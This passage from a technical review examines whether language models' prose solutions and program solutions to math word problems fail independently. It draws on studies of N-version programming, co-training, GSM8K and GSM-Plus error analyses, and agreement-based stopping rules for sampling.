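*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

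Imperfect programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests, as 81 of 146 pairs did. Many contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This is another formulation error, and it appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs.

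Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a trio can easily outvote it. The trios that failed averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed the errors that one program made alone but left nearly all the errors that a majority shared.

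A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), varied the model, the programming language and the prompt. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the code, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. About 66 percent of program pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 72 percent.

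The choice of model mattered most, the language mattered somewhat, and the prompt hardly mattered. Voting among three or five programs gave 43 to 44 percent of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure dropped to 27 percent for three programs and 24 percent for five.

That is discouraging for a check in which one model writes both solutions, though the evidence is indirect. Every solution in the study was a program, even when the model reasoned in prose first, so the study didn't compare prose answers with program output. Prose solutions may fail in ways that programs don't, as seems to happen with the multiplication problems. Nogueira and colleagues also chose problems of moderate difficulty with precise specifications, which leave less room for misreading than ordinary word problems do.

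### Learning from two views

Machine-learning researchers also came to the question of independence, by asking whether agreement could replace labels in training. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to recognize the home pages of university courses, one using the words on each page and the other using the words in links pointing to it. Each classifier then labeled the new pages it was most confident about, and both learned from the enlarged collection. Starting from 12 labeled pages, this method, called co-training, reached an error rate of 5.0 percent when the two classifiers' predictions were combined, compared with 11.1 percent without the unlabeled pages.

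Their proof that co-training can work requires each view to contain enough information to determine the label. It also requires the views to be conditionally independent given the label. If x₁ is the page, x₂ the links and y the true label, this means

P(x₁ | x₂, y) = P(x₁ | y).

The assumption is that once someone knows that a page belongs to a course, the words in the links give no further information about the words on the page. This is somewhat plausible, because different people write the page and the links. But Blum and Mitchell doubted it themselves, because it has an implausibly strong consequence. The two views would always agree under only four labelings of the pages, which are the correct one, its reverse, and the two that give every page the same label. Unlabeled data would therefore be almost enough to find the correct labeling. The four cases also show that agreement alone cannot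 distinguish a good pair of classifiers from a pair that answers "yes" to everything.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), turned agreement into a limit on error. If the views are conditionally independent, any information that the two classifiers share must come through the true label. Two classifiers that agree a great deal, and don't simply give every example the same label, must therefore know a lot about it. Suppose that whenever one classifier gives a particular label, the other gives a different one in a fraction d of cases. With plenty of data, and d below one half for every label, the second classifier's error rate for that label is at most

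d / (1 − 2d),

so 5 percent disagreement limits the error to about 5.6 percent. The guarantee holds only up to a consistent swap of labels, such as "yes" for "no" throughout, which a few labeled examples can rule out. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the independence assumption as at best approximately true in practice.

The 1,000 invented problems show how such a guarantee fails when the assumption is false. If the model never slips, its two formats never disagree, so d is zero. The formula would then limit the error to zero, even though the model is still wrong on the 60 problems it misread.

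### One model and one text

When one model writes both solutions from the same question, co-training's assumption of conditional independence fails. Given that Maria's true total is $132,000, a prose answer of $126,000 makes a program answer of $126,000 much more likely, because both answers depend on how the model read "a $2,000 raise each year". Co-training's other requirement can still hold, since a clearly worded question contains everything that either format needs.

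In Blum and Mitchell's terms, the two views x₁ and x₂ are identical here, because both are the question itself. They mention that when this is true of every example, unlabeled data may provide no useful information. Any independence between a prose solution and a program therefore has to come from what the model does with the text. Executing the code clearly adds some independence. Setting up the calculation in another form may add some too, though the shared geometric mistakes show that it often doesn't. Reading the question adds little or none if the model reads it the same way each time.

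Having the model restate the question before it writes the program would not necessarily help. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier software experiment that used specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three, so they were independent only in syntax. Similarly, a model that takes Maria's raise to be a single raise will probably include the single raise in its restatement too.

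## Which errors the formats share and which they do not

Only experiments can show how often a model misreads a question in both formats. Errors that make the two answers differ are the easiest to study, because anyone can find them by comparing the answers and then reading the solutions.

### Errors that separate the formats

*Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2023) examines 100 GSM8K questions on which ChatGPT's prose answer differed from its program's answer. The prose was right on 50 and the program on the other 50. The paper sorts the failed solutions by which of four abilities was lacking, with a fifth category for ambiguous questions and other leftovers. The programs were stronger in precise computation and in breaking a problem into parts, while the prose was stronger in flexibility in the direction of reasoning and in understanding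 the text.

One computation question is how much more it costs to repave a 490-meter street than a 150-meter one, at $194 per meter. The prose solution sets up the problem correctly but multiplies 194 by 490 and gets 94,860 instead of 95,060, an execution error that Python doesn't make.

The prose solution also fails on a question about Kim, who needs one $5 pack of cloths for each of eight clients, along with some bleach. It multiplies 8 by 5, treats the result as 40 packs, and multiplies by $5 again, which gives a loss of $140 a week instead of a $20 profit. The program avoids this formulation error because it stores the price of the cloths in a separate variable and charges it once per client.

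The program did worse on a question that called for working backwards. Seth is twice as old as Brooke, and in two years their ages will add up to 28. The prose solution let x be Brooke's age, solved 3x + 4 = 28, and found that Seth is 16. A program can solve equations too, but ChatGPT's program worked forward from the given numbers, using an invented age difference of 4, and returned 14.

In the example of an understanding error, two pairs of high heels together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots. The heels cost $99 in total, and the prose solution correctly gives $104 for the boots. The program subtracts the five dollars instead of adding it and returns $94. ChatGPT misread the sentence only when it wrote the program, so comparing the two answers can expose some misreadings.

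However, these 100 questions can't be used to study shared errors, because Zhao and colleagues chose only questions that ChatGPT answered correctly in exactly one format. That excluded every question it misread in both formats. They also chose the even split, so it doesn't show which format fails more often.

In *Parrot*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and the code-trained CodeLlama, on the MathQA set of mathematics problems and classified all the errors in each format. They drew up the categories by examining 50 errors from each format by hand, then used GPT-4 to sort the full set. About half of the prose errors were in calculation. Most of the program errors came from faulty reasoning, and about a quarter were wrongly defined variables. Both formats had comprehension errors, but the programs had fewer.

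That seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who found prose better for understanding problems. Some of the conflict may come from how errors are labeled. If a program for Maria's salary contains `raises = 1`, one reader might call it a misunderstanding and another a wrongly defined variable. The second label hardly applies to prose. The 2022 hand counts by Wei and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, have the same weakness.

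Jin and colleagues then trained the models to write a program first and turn it into prose, with access to the program's intermediate results. Llama 2's prose accuracy on MathQA rose from 22.6 to 48.8 percent, slightly above the 46.7 percent of its programs. This fits the finding that calculation was the main weakness of the prose. But this method also involves translation, in reverse, from program to prose, so agreement between the two would be poor evidence that the problem was set up correctly.

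Some misreadings are typical of code. *Python is Not Always the Best Choice* (2024) reports that programs often leave out one end of the interval between two dates, while people usually count both. A meeting from March 1 to March 5 lasts five days, but subtracting the dates gives four. A prose solution that counts both dates would disagree with the program and expose the error.

### How often both formats fail

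Zhao and colleagues also wanted to know how much a model could gain by choosing between its own two solutions, so they calculated the accuracy of an ideal chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either format has found it. The ideal chooser is wrong only when both formats are wrong, so its error rate is the share of problems that both formats get wrong.

The table gives the results on GSM8K. The last column is the product of the two error rates, which is the share of problems both formats would get wrong if their errors were independent.

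| Model | Prose right | Program right | Ideal chooser right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4% | 71.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% | 10.1% |
| ChatGPT | 80.8% | 79.2% | 89.4% | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 94.0% | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The two formats fail on the same question more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the discrepancy grows with the strength of the model. The rate of shared failures is just under 2 times the rate expected under independence for Codex and about 9 times for GPT-4. A plausible explanation is that stronger models make fewer slips, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions that are hard or faulty in ways that affect both formats.

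The "both wrong" column is w in the earlier formula for the reliability of an agreed answer. Zhao and colleagues do not report s, the probability that two wrong answers coincide, but their figures still set a lower limit on that reliability. ChatGPT's two formats were both right on 70.6 percent of the questions and both wrong on 10.6 percent. If every pair of wrong answers had matched, 70.6 / (70.6 + 10.6), or 87 percent, of the agreed answers would still have been right. The lower limit is 97 percent for GPT-4 and 75 percent for Codex. The true figures must be higher, because some pairs of wrong answers surely differed.

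Zhao and colleagues also ran ChatGPT's prose method a second time with a little randomness. With two prose runs, the ideal chooser gained 7.5 points over a single run, compared with 8.6 points for prose and a program. Both prose runs were wrong on 11.7 percent of the questions, only about one point more than the 10.6 percent for the mixed pair. By this measure, most of the benefit of adding a second format comes from making a second attempt.

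That comparison misses a possible advantage of the mixed pair, because it counts joint failures whether or not the wrong answers match. Two prose solutions might give the same wrong number more often than a prose solution and a program do. If so, switching formats would make agreement a better check even though it hardly changes how often both solutions fail.

In Zhao and colleagues' data, GPT-4's prose failed on 10 percent of a set of date questions, and both formats failed on 8.9 percent. When the prose was wrong, the program was therefore also wrong about nine times out of ten. If the errors had been independent, both formats would have failed on only 1.2 percent. This overlap is a reason for caution about using prose to correct code on dates, even though the accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-4o suggested it could work.

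### Eight wrong answers that matched

Saparkhan and colleagues present eight cases where a model's first prose solution and first program gave the same answer, but it did not match the answer key. They observe that the two solutions in such cases generally share a misinterpretation of the problem, but the reasoning and calculations that follow are consistent with it. Sylvie's salary and Sharon's bus, described earlier, are two of the eight.

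In another case, a hunter named Rick killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars last night. Today he killed three fewer cougars than last night and "three times as many wolves as cougars." The task is to find the total number of animals he killed over both days. Today he killed 15 − 3 = 12 cougars and 3 × 12 = 36 wolves, so the total is 10 + 15 + 12 + 36 = 73.

GPT-3.5 answered 82 in both formats. The prose works out that Rick killed 12 cougars today, but in the next sentence it multiplies 15 by 3 and gets 45 wolves. The program contains these lines:

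```
wolves_today = 3 * cougars_last_night
cougars_today = cougars_last_night - 3
```

Both solutions triple the wrong night's cougars, and every calculation after that is correct. The program follows the order of the sentence, which mentions the wolves before it gives the information needed to count today's cougars. The variable `cougars_today` did not yet exist when GPT-3.5 wrote the first line. That may explain the program's mistake, but it can't explain the same mistake in the prose solution, where the 12 already appeared.

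Another case comes from number theory. A 30-digit number consists of thirteen 7s and seventeen 3s, and the task is to find its remainder after division by 36. Since 36 = 4 × 9, it is enough to know the remainders after division by 4 and by 9. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder after division by 9. The digits here add up to 142, so that remainder is 7. The remainder after division by 4 depends only on the last two digits, which can be 33, 37, 73 or 77, and each of these leaves 1. The answer is therefore 25, the only number below 36 that leaves 1 when divided by 4 and 7 when divided by 9.

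GPT-4o used the digit sum for both divisions. Dividing 142 by 4 leaves 2, which leads to a final answer of 34. Its program did exactly the same and also returned 34. Yet Python could have settled the question without any number theory:

```
int("7" * 13 + "3" * 17) % 36
```

This program builds one such number, divides it, and returns 25. The interpreter could do the whole job, but GPT-4o used it only to apply the same faulty shortcut as the prose. When a problem is small enough, it may help to tell the model to write a program that constructs or simulates the situation directly, because a brute-force program is less likely to repeat a faulty shortcut.

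The table lists all eight cases. Its last column gives the majority answer when Saparkhan and colleagues collected up to 40 samples, half in each format.

| Question | Mistake in both solutions | Agreed answer | Answer key | Majority of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys in the third class | Counts the girls in that class and calls them boys | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| Rick's animals | Triples last night's cougars instead of today's | 82 | 73 | 82 |
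| Carlos's lemon tree | Stops at the year he breaks even | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Sylvie's salary | Applies one raise instead of three | $7,920 | $9,360 | $9,360 |
| Mike's stamp | Starts doubling from the old purchase price instead of the current offer | $20 | $40 | $20 |
| Sharon's bus | Takes the arrival time from the wrong column | 12:15 | 1:30 | 12:15 |
| Two wheels of fate | Treats two related results as independent | 13/50 | 3/10 | 13/50 |
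| 30-digit number | Applies the digit-sum rule to division by 4 | 34 | 25 | 34 |

Taking more samples corrected only one of the eight cases, the question about Sylvie's salary. GPT-4o usually answered that question correctly, but its first answer in each format, generated without randomness, was wrong. In the other seven cases, the majority answer was the same wrong answer as in the first pair. Saparkhan and colleagues report that this is the usual pattern and conclude that sampling mostly removes random errors and leaves misinterpretations in place.

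These are chosen examples, so they can't show how common each kind of shared error is. The models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder and Mistral-Large, all well behind current ones.

### Misreading or wrong method

At least one of the eight cases called misinterpretations is a formulation error. GPT-4o interpreted the question about the 30-digit number correctly but used a rule that does not apply. GPT-3.5's error on the question about the third class is probably also a formulation error. It correctly found that the school has 30 girls and that 27 of them are in the first two classes, then gave the remaining 3 as the number of boys.

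Researchers who classify errors usually distinguish misunderstanding a problem from using the wrong method or misapplying one. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) lists misunderstanding of the problem separately from a badly chosen strategy or a misapplied formula. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) separates comprehension errors from conceptual errors. In its examples, a model that computes an area instead of a perimeter makes a comprehension error, and one that uses the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference makes a conceptual error.

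For a circle, misreading the question and misremembering the formula can produce the same number, so the answer alone doesn't show which mistake the model made, and often the written solution doesn't either. The taxonomy in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* also labels each response only by its most critical mistake, so a misreading followed by a slip counts as one error.

The distinction still matters in practice because the remedies differ. A second method can expose a wrong rule, as direct division does for the 30-digit number, but it cannot expose the error in Maria's salary if both methods start from a single raise.

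### Adding a distraction

Researchers can provoke misreadings by changing a question in a controlled way. In *GSM-Plus*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) made eight altered versions of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and tested 25 models on them. Some of the models answer in prose and some in code. One alteration adds a sentence that is on topic but irrelevant to the answer.

In one question, Jack has $100 and Sophia gives him a fifth of her own $100, so he ends up with $120. An altered version adds that Sophia then bought a $30 book with her remaining money. MAmmoTH-13B, a model that writes programs, solved the original, but its program for the altered version subtracts 1/5 and then the price of the book from 100, and returns 69.8. Li and colleagues observe that the program turns every number in the text into a variable, whether or not the answer depends on it.

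Distractions reduce accuracy in both formats, usually more for programs. Among models with 13 billion parameters, two that write programs lost 40.6 and 43.9 percent of their original accuracy, while two that write prose lost 31.8 and 39.4 percent. These models also differ in their training, so the format may not explain the difference. A better comparison gave the same models different prompts on 120 questions and their altered versions. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B, the prompt that asked for a program did worst across the alterations.

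Even a change of notation could cause a misreading. One program correctly handled a question in which a boy "lost 1/4 of his marbles," but when the question said he lost 0.25 of his total marbles, it subtracted 0.25 from 80. Rewording a question without changing its numbers had surprisingly little effect on most models.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) investigated where in a model distractions cause errors. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B variants of GSM8K questions to answer in prose. Adding an irrelevant but plausible clause reduced its accuracy from 95.0 to 78.0 percent. A neutral clause containing the same numbers reduced it only to 89.8 percent, and one without numbers only to 94.1 percent. The drop therefore came mostly from what the clause seemed to mean, and the extra length had little effect.

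They then took questions that the model solved with the neutral clause but not with the distracting one. They overwrote the model's hidden states for the question with those from the neutral version, one layer at a time, as it processed the distracting version. Replacing them in the early layers, up to layer 22 of 80, fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, the replacement had almost no effect. The distracting clause therefore caused the error between those layers, where other tests indicated that the model selects which operations to perform.

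A further experiment supports that interpretation. Qu and Gomes disabled 297 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, in those layers. The model then solved only 2 percent of the questions it had got right before. Two annotators, who did not know which heads were off, read a sample of 60 failures. In 91 percent of them, they agreed that the model had read the problem correctly but used wrong or missing operations. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere produced such failures only 10 percent of the time.

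In this report's terms, a distraction therefore seems to cause a formulation error more often than a misreading. Comparing the two formats may not catch that error, because the model also has to choose the operations when it writes a program. If the distraction corrupts that choice, the program could easily contain the same irrelevant number as the prose. However, Qu and Gomes did not test programs, and the three models they studied date from 2024, so current models may ignore irrelevant clauses more reliably.

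Neither study counts how often a distraction leads both formats to the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues score prose and programs separately, and two formats with the same accuracy could still fail on different questions. A direct test would have one model answer each altered question in both formats and count the matching wrong answers.

### Removing a necessary fact

Another alteration in GSM-Plus removes information needed for the answer. In one original question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis session and 25 percent more in the second 20 minutes. In the altered version, he scores more in the second 20 minutes, but the amount is not given. GPT-4 correctly answered that the total cannot be determined. ToRA-13B, a model that combines prose with programs, wrote `second_half_points = first_half_points * 2` and returned 12.

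Python ran this without an error because the interpreter processes the invented factor of 2 like any other number. Li and colleagues found that most of the open models did similarly badly, with accuracy dropping by nearly 100 percent on questions with a missing fact.

Voting did not help GPT-3.5 recognize incomplete questions either. It recognized 40.8 percent of the 120 incomplete questions with a single prose solution and 40.0 percent with a vote of five. The same vote raised its accuracy on questions with changed numbers from 70.3 to 75.8 percent. This pattern fits the idea that voting removes occasional errors but not a consistent tendency to answer every question.

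Cross-format agreement might do better here, because an invented fact can differ between the two formats. If the prose assumes that Mike scored 25 percent more and the program doubles his score, the answers will differ, revealing the problem. But a model that remembers the original question from its training data could supply 25 percent both times. Both formats would then give 9, which the altered question does not support.

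### When the question or the key is wrong

Every count of shared errors relies on an answer key, and some of the errors come from the key or the question. In the lemon tree problem, Carlos spends $90 to plant a tree and makes $7.50 a year from it after expenses. The question is how many years it will take before he starts earning money. The key gives 13, because the thirteenth year is the first with an overall profit. But 12 is also a reasonable answer, since he has exactly recovered his $90 after 12 years. GPT-4o answered 12 in both formats, as did most of its samples. Whether this counts as a shared error depends on how one reads "before."

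Sylvie's question is also more ambiguous than it seems. The answer key is based on three raises in the three years after she completes her fifth. A reader who thinks she gets the first raise immediately would count four and arrive at $10,080. GPT-4o's single raise is still hard to defend, because the question's wording is "every year."

In the wheels of fate problem, contestants on a television show spin one wheel for a location and another for a survival tool, and a table shows how many got each combination. The question asks about a randomly selected participant, and the table shows that 6 of the 20 participants got the desert and a tent, so the answer key's 3/10 is right. In both formats, Mistral-Large instead treated the two wheels as independent, as real wheels would be.

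If both formats find the correct answer but the answer key is wrong, the question counts as a joint failure with matching wrong answers, just as it would if both had misread the question. If one GSM8K key in a hundred were wrong and the models answered those questions correctly, the faulty keys would account for about a third of GPT-4's joint failures in Zhao and colleagues' data, but less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. This could explain part of the rise in the ratio from Codex to GPT-4. A wrong answer can also count as correct if the person who wrote the key misread the question in the same way as the model.

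In 2025, researchers released GSM8K-Platinum, a revision of the GSM8K test that corrects wrong answer keys and drops ambiguous questions. Counts of shared errors on the original test would be more convincing if someone repeated them on the revision. This is especially true for strong models, because they make so few real errors that wrong answer keys can outnumber those errors.

Altered questions also need careful checking. GPT-4 drafted the distractions for GSM-Plus, and human reviewers accepted 88 percent of them. The reviewers checked, among other things, whether an added sentence changed the answer. If they had missed one that did, a model that used it correctly would have received no credit.

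### Exposing a shared misreading

One option is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. MetaMath-Mistral, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, failed on a question about two people's ages but solved a version that GPT-4 had rephrased. In Maria's problem, a person might write that her salary goes up by another $2,000 every year. If the agreed answer moves from $126,000 to $132,000, the original wording was causing trouble. If it stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the reading is right, since most models are stable under rewording and a consistent misreading would give the same answer again. The model being checked should not do the rewording, because it may write its own misreading into the new text.

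Listing the given facts before solving can help a model notice when one is missing. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 first extract the facts it needed, then set and calculate one goal at a time. It recognized 54.2 percent of the incomplete questions this way, up from 40.8 percent. The step-by-step goals may account for some of the improvement. A list of facts is also short enough for a person to compare with the question.

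Zhao and colleagues paired ChatGPT's prose with programs by Codex, but using a different model for the programs did not reduce the covariance described earlier. An ideal chooser between the two was right on 87.8 percent of the questions, so both were wrong on 12.2 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 5.5 percent. The difference of 6.7 points is the covariance, compared with 6.6 points for ChatGPT's prose and its own programs.

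That is only one pair of models, both from OpenAI, and some of the joint failures may come from faulty answer keys, which changing the model would not fix. In Nogueira and colleagues' study of programs, the choice of model made more difference than the language or the prompt. Two models might also misread a question in different ways, and the check would then catch the error because their wrong answers would disagree.

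The most direct way is for a person to read the setup. Programs make this easier because their variable names often show how the model interpreted the question. Anyone who has just read the question about Rick should reject `wolves_today = 3 * cougars_last_night`. Intermediate values also help. If the program prints Maria's salary for each year along with the plausible total of $126,000, the list $30,000, $32,000, $32,000, $32,000 makes it obvious that the program applied only one raise.

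People misread questions too, even when they have the answer. Saparkhan and colleagues explain Sylvie's case by calculating her salary as $7,200 × 1.1³, and they give the result as $9,360. That formula adds 10 percent of the current salary each year, which gives about $9,583. The question specifies 10 percent of the initial salary, so the correct calculation is $7,200 × 1.3, or $9,360.

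## Agreement as a filter on answers

Comparing a prose answer with a program's answer takes two samples and requires no change to the model. If the answers match, a system can accept the result. If they differ, it can draw more samples, ask a model to choose between the two solutions, or pass the question to a stronger and more expensive model. Someone building a training set can also use the comparison to keep only the solutions that match.

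### Stopping at a match

Self-consistency takes a lot of compute because it draws as many samples for an easy question as for a hard one, often 40. In a July 2026 study, Saparkhan and colleagues use agreement between the two formats to decide when to stop sampling. Their system first generates one prose solution and one program with the randomness switched off, so that each is the model's most confident attempt. If the answers match, it stops. Otherwise it keeps alternating between the formats, now with some randomness, until it finds a match or has used 40 samples.

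The loosest version of the rule accepts a match between any prose answer and any program answer so far, while the strictest accepts only a match between the first two. Every version also runs a second test, for questions that suit one format much better than the other. This test comes from an older method, adaptive consistency, which stops sampling once the leading answer is unlikely to lose its majority. If the leader has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the test uses a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution to calculate the probability that the leader's true share exceeds one half. A lead of four votes to none gives 96.9 percent, just short of the 97.5 percent that the mixed-format rules require, and five to none gives 98.4 percent.

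The group tested this on 500 problems from each of five benchmarks: GSM8K and SVAMP (word problems), MATH (competition problems), FinQA (questions about financial reports), and TabMWP (questions about tables). The table gives averages over these benchmarks and five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1.

| Rule | Accuracy | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 40 prose solutions | 84.6% | 40 |
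| Adaptive consistency, prose only | 84.6% | 7.2 |
| Stop if the first two prose solutions match | 84.0% | 6.4 |
| Stop if the first two programs match | 80.8% | 6.9 |
| Stop if the first prose solution and first program match | 85.6% | 6.3 |
| Stop at any match between prose and program | 85.4% | 4.3 |
| Adaptive consistency, both formats | 85.7% | 8.2 |
| Best vote among 20 prose solutions and 20 programs | 85.7% | 40 |

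On average, 78.6 percent of questions needed only two samples. Across all questions the mean was 4.3, so the others must have averaged about 13.

Saparkhan and colleagues report a 9.3-fold reduction in samples, from 40 to 4.3. Most of this reduction doesn't require a second format, since adaptive consistency on prose alone uses 7.2 samples. Newer voting methods may narrow the gap further. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes one that used 6.8 times fewer samples than fixed and adaptive baselines, though nobody seems to have compared it with the cross-format rule on the same questions.

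The accuracy gain over prose voting is small, at 0.8 to 1.0 points, and uneven. Compared with adaptive consistency on prose, stopping at any match gained 1.6 points on MATH and 1.5 on FinQA, but nothing on GSM8K or TabMWP. The gain comes from mixing the two formats rather than from stopping when they agree, since adaptive consistency reached 85.7 percent when it counted votes from both formats without giving cross-format matches any special weight. Stopping at a match between formats reduces the number of samples from 8.2 to as few as 4.3.

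In the table, stopping when two prose solutions match lowers accuracy by about half a point compared with a full prose vote, while stopping when the first prose solution and the first program match barely lowers it compared with the best mixed vote. This suggests that a wrong answer is less likely to recur across formats than within one. Zhao and colleagues counted joint failures whether or not the wrong answers matched, so their counts could not show this. The ablation, though, reports only overall accuracy and sample counts. If two prose solutions match more often than a prose solution and a program do, the prose rule stops more often, and it would lose more accuracy even if each match were equally reliable.

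### When one match is enough

A match on the first attempt is better evidence that an answer is correct than a match after many failures. After five rounds, there are 25 ways to pair a prose answer with a program answer, so two wrong answers have many more chances to match. Saparkhan and colleagues account for this with a formula based on Bayes' rule.

The formula needs three probabilities. The first, c, is the probability that an answer is "safe" to stop at, which means that it is correct or that the full vote would also be wrong. The second, a₁, is the probability that an answer in the other format matches it. The third, a₂, is the probability that it is safe given one match. They determine how often matches occur for safe answers (q₁) and for unsafe ones (q₀):

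q₁ = a₁a₂ / c

q₀ = a₁(1 − a₂) / (1 − c)

If k of the t answers in the other format match, the probability that the answer is safe is

c·q₁ᵏ(1 − q₁)ᵗ⁻ᵏ / [c·q₁ᵏ(1 − q₁)ᵗ⁻ᵏ + (1 − c)·q₀ᵏ(1 − q₀)ᵗ⁻ᵏ].

Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 97.5 percent. For GPT-3.5, the average values are c = 0.840, a₁ = 0.527 and a₂ = 0.996, which give q₁ = 0.62 and q₀ = 0.013. If the first prose answer matches the first program answer, the probability is 99.6 percent and sampling stops. If only one of five prose answers matches, the probability is about 84 percent and sampling continues. A second match among the five would raise it to 99.8 percent.

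To estimate the three values, the group ran full sampling on 100 training problems from each benchmark and compared the results with the known answers. This version of the rule therefore needs an answer key, but only for setup. The simpler versions in the table don't need one because they treat a₂ as 1 and accept a single match, however late it comes.

The shortcut made little difference for the five large models, but it mattered for the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B described earlier, which scored 49.8 percent on MATH when stopping at any match and 51.4 percent with a full prose vote. Using the formula and looking only for matches with the first prose or program answer raised the score to 51.6 percent with about 12 samples. Accepting only a match between the first two answers gave 52.6 percent with about 14 samples, close to the 52.8 percent from pooling all 40 votes. The late matches were apparently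 the unreliable ones, as the number of pairs would suggest.

### Safe answers and correct answers

The estimates of a₂ run from 0.991 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.999 for GPT-4o. A wrong answer counts as safe if the full vote would also have been wrong, so these estimates are not the share of agreed answers that are right. Suppose a model usually misreads Maria's raise. Its first prose solution and first program agree on $126,000, and a vote among 40 samples would give the same answer. Stopping at two loses no accuracy, so the answer is safe. Seven of the eight agreed wrong answers in the previous section are safe in this sense, all except the one about Sylvie's salary.

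The published averages show that the two measures can differ widely. On FinQA, the rule that stops at any match used an average of 3.9 samples per question, so at most 5 percent of questions can have run to the full 40. Since 28.1 percent of the final answers were wrong, at least 23 percent of all questions stopped early on a wrong answer. Some of those stops may have come from the majority test instead of a match, and the answer key may be at fault in others. Even so, the rule was wrong on about a quarter of the questions it stopped early, although it almost never gave up a correct answer by stopping.

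The measure suits its intended purpose. Someone who would otherwise draw 40 samples wants to know whether the other 38 would change the result, and a₂ shows that they rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. To decide whether to trust the answer, though, a user needs to know the share of agreed answers that match the answer key.

There is also little evidence that agreement helps once all 40 samples are available. Saparkhan and colleagues tried a vote that ranks any answer found in both formats above all the others. It scored 85.5 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for pooling all the votes. With 20 samples in each format, the popular answers nearly always appear in both, so the priority rule seldom changes the winner. When it does, the new winner can be worse. Suppose 15 of 20 prose solutions give Maria $132,000, but most of the programs crash and none returns that answer. If one program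 and one prose solution both make the single-raise misreading and give $126,000, the rule would choose $126,000 with only two votes.

### How well agreement tracks correctness

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used answer keys to test how well agreement among sampled answers predicts whether the most common answer is right, though the samples did not mix prose and code. Ding measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The audit covered 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, drawing 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

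Higher agreement predicts a better chance of being right, but only weakly. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that more agreement always came with a better chance of being right. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. This is consistent with the arithmetic in the earlier section, because two wrong answers are far more likely to match when there are only four options, as on GPQA.

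The full-size GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models on GPQA, but its agreement was the least informative. At least 80 percent of its samples agreed on 77 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. It was also no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Asking mini to reason step by step before answering reduced the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39 to 28 percent. Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, mini kept the same majority answer on only 35 percent of them.

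A program that calculates a value before anyone looks at the options would avoid that last problem, but it might not avoid a shared misconception. The audit found some evidence that even models from different companies share misconceptions. On 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong 15 times, and in 10 of those cases they chose the same wrong option, compared with about five expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 in 10 of their 14 shared failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be chance. These fractions, which range from 0.50 to 0.71, directly estimate s, the probability that two wrong answers coincide. Since GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48 to 63 percent of the questions, between a fifth and almost half of the agreed answers were wrong. The samples are small, the models are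 no longer current, and Ding suspects that a few of the answer keys are mistaken.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped when there was a consensus used 19.8 samples instead of 50, and the error rate stayed at 60 percent. Such a rule could score close to 100 percent on Saparkhan and colleagues' measure of safety even if most of its answers were wrong.

### Choosing between two answers

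When the prose and program solutions give different answers, at least one is wrong, and a model can try to identify which. A 2023 system by Zhao and colleagues accepts the answer without further checks if the two solutions agree. Otherwise, it shows the model the question and both solutions, and asks it to pick the better one and explain the choice. The prompt starts with a few worked examples, each with a deliberate error in one of the solutions.

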